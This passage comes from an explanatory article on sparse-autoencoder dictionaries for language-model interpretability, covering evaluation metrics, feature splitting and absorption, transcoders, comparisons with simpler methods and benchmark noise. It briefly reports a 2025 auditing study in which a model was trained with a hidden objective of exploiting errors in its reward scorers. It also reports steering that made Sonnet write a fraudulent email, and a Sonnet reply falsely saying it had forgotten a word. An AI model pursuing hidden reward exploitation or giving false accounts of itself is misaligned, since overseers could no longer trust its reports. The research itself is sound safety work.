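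The generalization was also incomplete. Some latents were active on many images regardless of the images' content, and the researchers had to filter these out by comparing different pictures. Latents for basic Python syntax worked to some extent on Java, but not on less similar languages such as Haskell.

### OpenAI's measures of quality

OpenAI announced its GPT-4 dictionary on 6 June 2024 in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, which describes the latents as "oft-interpretable patterns". Gao and colleagues found latents that responded to one concept in several languages, or to technical subjects such as algebraic rings. They focused less than Anthropic on individual examples and more on measures for comparing whole dictionaries.

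**Recovery of expected features.** For each of the 61 classification tasks mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues fitted a small classifier to every latent and kept the best result:

Probe loss = minimum over i, w and b of the average of −y ln s − (1 − y) ln(1 − s), where s = σ(wuᵢ + b)

Here uᵢ is the latent's pre-activation, y is the correct answer (1 or 0), and σ turns any number into a probability. The classifier can only rescale and shift the latent's value, so the latent has to carry the information. A wider dictionary has an advantage because it offers more latents to choose from, but that can't explain why the scores also improved as each GPT-4 dictionary trained at a fixed width. The GPT-4 latents also did better than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. The measure's main weakness is that researchers have to guess in advance which features a model should have.

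**Explainability.** An explanation can fit every example where a latent is active and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers all these cases, but low precision because it also predicts activity in many texts where the neuron is inactive. To measure precision and recall with little compute, they used an automatic method that finds the shortest piece of text that still activates a latent, then tests which of its tokens can be replaced without losing the activation. The resulting patterns are easy to check but can describe only simple latents.

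**Sparsity of effects.** Gao and colleagues expected that switching off a meaningful latent would change the scores of only a few possible next tokens. They recorded these changes over 16 positions in a list d with N entries and calculated:

Share affected = (‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂)² / N

If 10 of 100 entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the score is 10%. The latents tested scored between 10% and 14%, compared with 60% for coordinates of the residual stream.

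The main comparisons used GPT-2 small, where wider dictionaries generally did better but more active latents had mixed effects:

| Measure | More latents in the dictionary | More latents active on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of expected features | Better | Better at first, then worse |
| Explainability with token patterns | Better | Worse |
| Sparsity of effects | Better | Better at first, then worse |

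The reversals occurred with 512 active latents, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. With that many active, many latents fired on a large share of tokens, and their effects became harder to interpret. There is less evidence for GPT-4 itself, mainly the classification tasks and the effect on the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear concept.

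### Ten percent of GPT-4's compute

Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure Bricken and colleagues had used, the share of loss recovered compared with setting the activations to zero.

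The two figures differ so much because setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers have computed. Suppose that this raised the loss from 2 to 12. A dictionary that raised it to 2.18 would recover 98.2% of the difference. The remaining 0.18 looks small on that scale, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a gap of this kind can correspond to a large difference in training. (The losses are invented for the example, as OpenAI did not publish them.)

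The 10% figure shows that the reconstructions lacked a substantial part of what GPT-4 uses to predict text, even though they replaced only one layer's residual stream. It doesn't mean that the dictionary explains only a tenth of GPT-4, and it doesn't measure whether people can understand the part that the reconstructions kept.

### Labels and weak activations

Much of the criticism in May 2024 concerned Anthropic's labels. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits the latent well only when it is very active, which it estimates from a graph to be less than 10% of the time. Claude 3 Opus judged the bridge irrelevant to a typical text where the latent is active. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, reached a similar conclusion and would trust a label only when the latent is above roughly 30% to 40% of its maximum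 activation.

Templeton and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They pointed out that the largest activations have the most effect on Sonnet, and that setting very weak ones to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. Counting activations can be misleading. If a latent has 90 activations of strength 1 and 10 of strength 20, the strong ones make up 10% of the count but 69% of the total strength. But weak activations still have some effect on the model, and they matter when a latent is used as a detector. An alarm based on the latent for code errors would give many false alarms with a low threshold and miss real errors with a high one.

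*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also questioned whether SAEs find important concepts consistently. Of 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic listed for the smallest dictionary, only 7 had a related latent in the list for the largest. A commenter pointed out that the lists were not exhaustive, so this is weak evidence. But users can't count on finding a particular concept, as the missing London boroughs also show.

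### Did the examples show practical use?

Another objection was that striking examples don't show that a dictionary is useful. A stronger test would choose a task in advance, such as removing a particular harmful behaviour, and compare the dictionary with fine-tuning and other existing methods on that task.

The examples closest to practical use concerned safety. Sonnet normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but it wrote a fraudulent one when the researchers raised a latent for scam emails to ten times its maximum. In another experiment, they asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, although it can't delete anything from the conversation. When they raised a latent for inner conflict to twice its maximum, Sonnet instead gave the word and said that it could not forget it.

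Templeton and colleagues compared steering with latents to one simpler method, which steers along the average difference between activations on a few positive and negative examples of a concept. In most of the cases they tried, this failed to change Sonnet's behaviour as intended, even where steering with a latent worked. The comparison covered only a few cases, and other methods could do better with more examples. Templeton and colleagues left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

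A latent for deception doesn't show that Sonnet deceives people, since a model trained on many stories will have learned about lying. "Scaling Monosemanticity" says that its results don't show that any of the latents are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

Burget thought the study mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model, and that this had worked well but had not made any of the old problems go away. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* likewise found the SAE almost identical to those of eight months earlier, except that it was much wider.

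## Which faults remained as dictionaries grew?

A larger dictionary can include rarer concepts, but it doesn't make each latent a more reliable indicator of its concept. Wider SAEs tend to divide concepts more finely, and their general latents miss more of the cases they seem to cover. Widening an SAE also reduces only part of the reconstruction error and can't recover information in other layers. From 2025, researchers began to test how much these faults matter in practice, often by comparing SAEs with much simpler methods.

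### One concept, several latents

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one, as when the San Francisco latent became eleven. Splitting lets an SAE reconstruct each variant of a concept more accurately while still using only one latent at a time.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with a simple task, recognising a token's first letter. They trained classifiers that could use only a few latents and scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. They counted a concept as split if adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a latent for tokens starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with capital "L". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

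This kind of splitting does little harm, because anyone who finds both latents can combine them. Splitting is worse when no latent is left for the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, which may be the concept the subject model uses.

Latents can also combine concepts that would be clearer if separated. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

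In *SAEBench*, most types of SAE isolated concepts less well as they grew. The test removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied that number. They suspected that feature splitting or absorption was the cause. The wider SAEs may also have been further from convergence, because every width was trained on the same amount of data.

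### Why a general latent falls silent

In feature absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but fails to activate on some examples of it because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. The sparsity objective rewards this whenever one feature implies another.

Suppose that a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The token "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), and "short" has (1, 1), because it also starts with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both tokens exactly:

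| Token | Activation | Amounts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The first dictionary matches the model's features, but its L1 penalty on "short" is 2λ, compared with 1.41λ for the second. An L0 penalty is also lower for the second dictionary, because it uses one latent for "short" instead of two. Under TopK, this frees a place for another latent. The encoder can easily produce the second dictionary's activations. Weights of (1, −1) make the first latent fire on "sun" but not on "short", and weights of (0, 1.41) make the second fire only on "short".

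The second dictionary works only because "short" always starts with S. If the feature for "short" could occur alone, with the activation (0, 1), the second latent would wrongly add "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever both occurred, and the direction of the latent for the specific feature became the sum of the two features' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

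They then found a real example in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

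Switching off the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. Once the "starts with S" component had been removed from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for the word was therefore carrying spelling information that the model used.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature. Karvonen and colleagues extended the measure to cover such cases and again found that absorption increased with width, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

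Absorption is a serious problem for safety monitoring because a latent for deceptive behaviour could look reliable on every example a researcher checks and still miss particular kinds of deception. In a larger dictionary, it would probably miss more of them.

### The error that width doesn't remove

Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seemed to approach a floor as dictionaries grew. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error itself, mostly in Gemma Scope SAEs. They split it into two parts:

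x − x̂ = Bx + r

B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation x, and r is the part of the error that B doesn't predict. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the error contains that feature's direction, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A linear map can approximately predict this part of the error from x, so r, which the researchers called nonlinear error, is less likely to consist of missing features.

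The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error across SAEs, and for less in wider ones. In the middle layers, widening the SAE at a fixed L0 reduced the linear part but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. In other layers, the nonlinear part also fell somewhat. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear part.

Two further tests suggest that the distinction between the linear and nonlinear parts of the error is real. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. They also replaced the original encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents, which reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

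Wider dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. The nonlinear error worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise. But the forecast that it will persist in much wider SAEs assumes that the trend seen in the middle layers continues.

### Features spread across layers

An ordinary SAE reads activations from only one place in the model. If several layers each add part of a feature, no single layer's output contains the whole feature. Anthropic calls this cross-layer superposition. Reading the residual stream, as Templeton and colleagues did, captures only the parts added by earlier layers, and widening the dictionary at the same place adds no information about later layers.

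Engels and colleagues used the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of Gemma 2 9B to predict the error of an SAE on the residual stream at layer 20. Each earlier SAE could account for between 6% and 10% of the error. Most of the error remained unexplained, so features spread over several layers are unlikely to be its only source.

Later methods addressed this by changing what the dictionary has to reconstruct. One of them is the transcoder, which Gemma Scope 2 also includes:

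ŷ = D · ReLU(Ex + a) + b

An SAE shows which concepts are present before and after an MLP layer, but tracing one to the other still means going through all the layer's polysemantic neurons. A transcoder replaces that step with sparse latents. It takes the layer's input x and computes ŷ, a prediction of the layer's output y. Its loss replaces ‖x − x̂‖² with ‖y − ŷ‖² and still enforces sparsity. In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda found transcoders at least comparable to SAEs in sparsity, accuracy and interpretability.

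A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced later that year, reads several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared list of latents:

z = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗxₗ + a)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ

The index l runs over the layers. Each latent has a separate dictionary direction for every layer, so it can represent a feature that changes across layers. If a feature persists through 20 layers, 20 separate SAEs may each need a latent for it, whereas a crosscoder can use one. This reduces the number of latents to interpret but not the number of weights, because that one latent still needs encoder and decoder weights for all 20 layers.

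The latents of a cross-layer transcoder read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In 2025, Anthropic used these transcoders to trace the steps models take to reach an answer. When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time.

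| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | An MLP layer's input | The same layer's output | SAEs do not show how a layer computes its output |
| Crosscoder | Several layers | The same layers | Features spread or repeated across layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | Both of these |

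Much of the SAE recipe carried over to multi-layer tools, including the wide hidden layer, the sparsity rules and the treatment of dead latents. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders used JumpReLU with a tanh penalty, and Google DeepMind started its multi-layer tools from trained SAEs. Changing what is learned does not by itself remove the incentive for absorption, because a sparsity rule still rewards using one latent where two would describe the features better.

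### Comparisons with simpler methods

If SAEs separate a model's concepts, their latents should help with practical tasks such as classification. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope SAEs. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence logically follows from another.

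They compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with five standard methods that use the model's activations directly. For each dataset, they chose a method using validation data, then measured its accuracy on separate test data. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Reporting the best SAE for each task would have exaggerated its value, since one of many SAEs may do well by luck.

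With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen as the best option on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAEs among the options slightly lowered average performance on the test data. SAEs also gave no consistent benefit with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts. Dictionary width made relatively little difference, although none of these SAEs was nearly as wide as the largest ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

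The latents made some classifiers easier to inspect. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", one of the eight selected latents responded to mentions of living rooms, while another had a label about scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved performance on altered texts, but similar pruning made performance worse on a task about politicians.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, simple linear classifiers worked almost perfectly, even on types of data missing from training, while classifiers based on SAE latents did worse. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but did not abandon SAEs, and it released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

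SAEs also did poorly at steering, the technique behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering at four places in two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each place, taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

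In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than steering along the difference between average activations on positive and negative examples. Templeton and colleagues had found the opposite in a small comparison, where steering along this difference usually failed. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is stronger evidence because they tested far more concepts and used 144 examples for each, but it does not cover dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

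Part of the problem may be how people choose and label latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervised methods for both steps, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, on the AxBench tests. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that the original labels did not identify. But the approach requires labelled data for each concept, which removes one of the main reasons to use an SAE instead of a supervised method.

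### Where dictionaries helped investigators

These comparisons start with a known concept, which favours methods that can learn from labelled examples. An SAE may be more useful when investigators don't know what to look for. Anthropic researchers tested such a case in a 2025 auditing exercise. They trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was unusual about it.

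Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. SAEs helped in the successful investigations, but the teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. SAEs can therefore contribute to an audit, but the exercise does not show how much worse the teams would have done without them.

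Kantamneni and colleagues cite a few other positive cases. In one study, when labelled data was scarce, switching off latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Other work they cite used latents to find and remove bias from classifiers. They caution that each study covers a single example and that the comparison methods vary in quality.

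### Random directions and random starts

A different kind of test checks whether an SAE's scores depend on what it has learned. Earlier work had found that SAEs score similarly whether they are trained on real transformers or on ones with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the real model and made part of the SAE random.

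The first experiment used artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a much harder problem than Conjecture's two features per dimension. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, though it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the difference did not show up in reconstruction.

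On real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored about as well on automated interpretability (0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), classification with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

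These SAEs could still learn a lot while staying "close" to their starting points. A direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. It could then have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Freezing the dictionary completely is a stricter test, and it lowered performance more. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one comparison, and the score for editing factual answers fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen dictionary still matched the ordinary one on single-latent classification, with a score of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues treat their results as a criticism of current tests, not as proof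 that SAEs learn nothing.

The random starting weights also affect which latents an SAE learns. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the starting weights. Only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. A single dictionary therefore can't be the one correct list of the model's concepts, though the unshared latents may still be interpretable, and different runs may find different parts of a larger set of features.

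### Can the benchmarks tell dictionaries apart?

Some of the apparent differences between dictionaries may come from the tests themselves. David Chanin, who had led the work on absorption, examined six of the measures in *SAEBench*. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The table gives some of the average scores and the smallest difference that a single run of each of two SAEs can reliably establish:

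| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Classification with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing an unwanted association, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeting one concept among several, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last measure tests whether switching off latents for one concept damages a classifier for that concept but not classifiers for related concepts. At 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

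The last two measures in the table had a more basic problem. When researchers switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 latents, the score for removing an unwanted association still fell during training for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. On artificial data with known features, this score was also negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality when many latents were switched off. The artificial data helps because a score that falls during training could reflect real harm, since training might increase splitting or absorption. Chanin concluded that researchers should not use either measure to evaluate SAEs.

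This weakens the evidence that wider dictionaries isolate concepts less well, and some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, because both depend partly on these measures. It doesn't affect the absorption results in the same way. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, and the toy model and the experiments on "short" provide independent evidence for the mechanism.

The most reliable measure, which *SAEBench* had adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues, used 113 datasets, but even it had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three random starts each, and on several other measures every start gave a different winner. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the similar ones.

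Artificial data avoids some of this noise. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several faults of real SAEs, including good reconstruction with poor latents. It also shows that SAEs that replace the single-step encoder with matching pursuit, a more powerful search, can use the interference between overlapping features to improve their reconstructions without learning the features.

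## How much of the progress came from ideas, and how much from engineering and scale?

Most of the faults that survived in wide dictionaries come from the objective, which stays the same however wide the dictionary gets. It doesn't follow that new ideas produced those dictionaries. To judge that, it helps to separate four kinds of contribution:

- A new idea changes what researchers look for, or what would count as finding it. The 2022 account of superposition is an example.
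- A training fix changes how an SAE reaches a low loss, but leaves the method's aim and theory as they were. Resampling dead latents is one.
- Compute and data put larger numbers into the same formulas: more latents, more training steps, more text.
- Infrastructure lets researchers run a calculation faster, or run it at all. A sparse kernel should give the same answer as the slower program it replaces.

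Some contributions count both as ideas and as engineering or scale. TopK changed the training objective by replacing the term that makes latents sparse, but the rule dated from 2013, and part of its appeal was practical. Scaling laws came from language-model training, and their main use was to allocate compute well. Researchers chose an SAE over a stronger solver partly because an SAE was fast enough to learn from billions of activation vectors.

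A reasonable rule is to count a borrowed method as an idea if it changed the target. By that rule, TopK is a modest idea, and the scaling laws belong mostly with compute. Four kinds of evidence help in judging the balance between ideas, engineering and scale: the date of each ingredient, the changes in the objective, experiments that remove one ingredient, and the researchers' own accounts.

### Most of the ideas came first

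The mathematics came from signal processing and neuroscience. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang described signals with a few elements of an oversized dictionary, and Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned the dictionary itself from natural images. Olshausen and Field used the sparse factors to model biological neurons. Templeton and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers reversed the roles, treating a language model's neurons as the data and the sparse factors as the features they hope to find.

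Groups led by Manaal Faruqui and Sanjeev Arora next applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the vectors that language models use to represent words. Anant Subramanian and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on them. Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, then applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer.

| Date | Ingredient | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Sparse coding with an oversized dictionary (Mallat and Zhang) | Idea |
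| 1996 | Learning the dictionary from data (Olshausen and Field) | Idea |
| From 2007 | Sparse autoencoders | Idea |
| 2013 | k-sparse autoencoder, the source of TopK | Idea |
| 2015 to 2018 | Sparse methods on word embeddings (Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian) | Idea |
| 2021 | Dictionary learning on a transformer (Yun) | Idea |
| September 2022 | Toy models and the account of superposition | Idea |
| Late 2022 | SAE as a remedy for superposition (Conjecture) | Idea, a modest one |
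| October 2023 | Resampling, and training on 8 billion vectors | Training fix, data |
| April 2024 | SAE scaling laws | Mostly compute |
| April 2024 | Dictionary directions of any length, encoder started as a copy of the decoder | Training fix |
| April 2024 | Gated SAEs | Idea |
| June 2024 | Auxiliary loss, sparse kernels | Training fix, infrastructure |

Every entry before 2023 is an idea, and most of the later ones are training fixes, scale or infrastructure. Judging by the dates alone, the people who built the large dictionaries were mainly applying ideas that others had already worked out.

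But a method may be first described long before anyone has a reason to use it on a large language model. Yun and colleagues learned a dictionary with no more directions than the residual stream had dimensions. If the superposition account is right, a dictionary of that size has to merge or leave out most of the features. The practical lesson of 2022 was that the dictionary should be much wider than the space it describes, and Conjecture and Anthropic both then built such dictionaries.

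The idea of superposition was not entirely new either. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern notion to earlier studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. They also say that superposition is closely related to compressed sensing, and is "arguably just taking these ideas seriously" for neural networks. The toy models added a demonstration, which led several groups to try dictionary learning on language models. Choosing among the possible remedies took further judgement. Bricken and colleagues credited Conjecture with concentrating on the SAE while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several approaches.

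### The same objective, 256 times wider

Anthropic's objectives of October 2023 and April 2024 look different as written. Templeton and colleagues used the second for Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Part | 2023 | 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ReLU(E(x − b) + a) | ReLU(Ex + a) | Can compute the same latents |
| Reconstruction | Dz + b | Dz + b | None |
| Error | Squared error, averaged over the vector's entries | Squared error, summed over the entries | Changes the scale of λ |
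| Penalty | λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every ‖Dᵢ‖ equal to 1 | λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖Dᵢ‖, with directions of any length | Same lowest loss |
| Widest dictionary | 131,072 latents | 33,554,432 latents | 256 times wider |

The row on the penalty matters most, because in April 2024 Anthropic named this as probably its most important change since 2023. A short calculation shows that it leaves the problem as it was. Take any SAE with dictionary directions of any length, and rescale each latent:

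E′ᵢ = ‖Dᵢ‖Eᵢ

a′ᵢ = ‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ

D′ᵢ = Dᵢ / ‖Dᵢ‖

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the new latent activation is z′ᵢ = ‖Dᵢ‖zᵢ. Then z′ᵢD′ᵢ = zᵢDᵢ, so the reconstruction stays the same. The 2023 penalty on the new SAE is λ Σᵢ z′ᵢ, which equals the 2024 penalty on the old one. Every SAE allowed under the 2024 rule can therefore be converted into one that satisfies the 2023 rule with the same loss. Anthropic did this conversion after training to keep its analysis code simple.

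If the lowest possible loss is the same, the change can only have helped by making a low loss easier to reach, so it is a training fix. A detail in the 2023 paper may explain how. Its first version reset every dictionary direction to length 1 after each step. This discarded part of the update, so the optimizer's running averages included gradients that the SAE had not fully followed. Bricken and colleagues got a small but real improvement by removing that part of the gradient before the step. When directions can have any length, this mismatch doesn't arise.

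The new recipe's benefit is hard to see in small dictionaries. In April 2024, SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the MLP layer of a one-layer model, recovered 91.4%, 96.4% or 98.3% of the loss, depending on λ, with about 20, 39 or 100 latents active on each token. The 2023 dictionary of the same width had recovered 94.5%, within that range. The comparison is rough, since the subject models and sparsity may differ, but it suggests that the new recipe mattered less for improving small dictionaries than for making large ones more likely to train successfully. According to Anthropic, the 2023 setup often produced higher loss, many dead latents or many near-copies of the same latent at large widths.

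The team also chose changes incrementally. It welcomed any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified training at about the same loss. It acknowledged that this work didn't address the gap between a low loss and a useful dictionary.

OpenAI did change the objective, by adopting TopK, but Anthropic built a dictionary twice as wide without it.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

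If removing an ingredient makes a dictionary much worse, the dictionary depended on it. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence of this kind. Arthur Conmy also reports some informal tests on a one-layer model in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*.

| Ingredient | Subject model | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss and parallel start | GPT-2 small | Up to 90% of latents dead |
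| Limits on gradient size | GPT-4 | Training unstable at higher learning rates |
| Directions of length 1, with TopK | GPT-2 small | Slightly higher error |
| Encoder biases, with TopK | GPT-2 small | Same final error, slightly slower training |
| Resampling aimed at badly reconstructed inputs | One-layer model | Much less loss recovered than with that form of resampling, even with random resets |
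| Low learning rate just after each reset | One-layer model | Somewhat less loss recovered |
| Shuffled activations | One-layer model | No harm, and possibly better results |
| Directions of any length, with an L1 penalty | Claude 3 Sonnet | No published test |
| Sparse kernels and tensor sharding | GPT-4 | Not feasible at full size, in the researchers' judgement |

The shuffling result surprised Conmy, who had expected training to get much worse. He still didn't recommend giving up shuffling. His data loader already mixed the order of the documents, and the runs were short.

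These tests work best for things that are easy to remove. A researcher can remove an auxiliary loss in an afternoon, but nobody can test how research in 2023 would have gone without the theory of superposition. Infrastructure is also hard to test at the largest sizes, because nobody does the run without it. The table therefore has precise results for training fixes, a judgement for infrastructure and nothing for ideas. These differences reflect what people can test more than how much each contributed.

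Such tests also can't divide the credit into shares. In OpenAI's experiment on GPT-2 small, a dictionary of 2 million latents with no remedies for dead latents could end up with only about 200,000 alive. Suppose the remedies keep nearly all 2 million alive. Removing them would then reduce the number of living latents by 90%, while keeping them but going back to 131,072 latents would reduce it by about 94%. The two losses add up to 184% because the number of living latents is the width multiplied by the share that survives. The remedies also help less in a narrow dictionary, which loses fewer latents anyway.

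Judged by raw quantities, compute looks like the dominant factor. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of SAE weights times the number of training vectors. The widest one-layer dictionary had 134 million weights and trained on 8 billion vectors. If GPT-4's activation vectors have 10,000 entries, as assumed earlier, its dictionary had about 336 billion weights and trained on 40 billion vectors. That is about 12,500 times as much compute, before any savings from sparse kernels. This figure excludes the compute used to train GPT-4 itself, without which there would have been fewer abstract concepts to find.

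The tenfold gains in living latents and in speed are much smaller than 12,500, but that number measures the resources researchers used, and the gain in living latents is an improvement in what those resources produced. Without the remedies, much of the increase in resources would have gone to latents that did nothing.

### What the researchers said about it

When Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 of a "difficult engineering and scaling problem", they were making a forecast. They called the problem a silver lining because leading AI companies know how to solve such problems. The forecast suited them, since they worked at one of those companies, Anthropic, but they made it before they knew whether the method would work on a production model.

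The paper's statement of author contributions lists infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms first, and says that the other authors found it hard to convey how much effort Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton had put into trying out algorithms and settings. The statement also credits people for ideas. Bricken argued for using SAEs, and Brian Chen trained the models and found the counterexample that persuaded the team to stop trying to build language models without superposition. Many of the authors had earlier tested dictionary learning on toy problems and small image models, which led to several of the improvements in the algorithm.

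By 2024 the list of credited work had changed. In their contribution statement, Templeton and colleagues credit people with creating a system to manage interdependent jobs, splitting the SAE across processors, collecting and shuffling activations, responding to failed tests, and cleaning up the code, which involved ten people. They describe the algorithmic improvements as the result of many experiments. Tom Conerly argued for regularly running a standard set of SAEs so that the team could compare experiments against them and notice when something had broken. Know-how also moved between groups, as when Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of the parallel 2023 project, came to Anthropic. That project had mainly studied residual streams, and at Anthropic he checked that dictionary learning on the residual stream would work for Sonnet's architecture.

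A list of tasks shows where people's time went, but not how much the result depended on each task. A list of work done in 2024 would also leave out a theory published in 2022.

In June 2024, Anthropic wrote that it considered research and engineering "inseparable", and that its early papers, including the one on toy models, had needed relatively little engineering. The post was an advertisement for engineers, and the team of 18 wanted at least five more senior ones, so Anthropic had reason to stress how much engineering mattered. Yet it wrote that the team didn't know at first whether SAEs would work, and put more into infrastructure only as experiments made it more confident. It explained that many research ideas fail, so building for them early would waste effort. By this account, the heavy engineering came after signs that the idea worked.

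In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Anthropic's roundtable on scaling, Strad reports that the researchers found the mathematics of the SAE fairly simple and the distributed infrastructure the main challenge. This is a second-hand account of the same team's view, so it adds little independent support.

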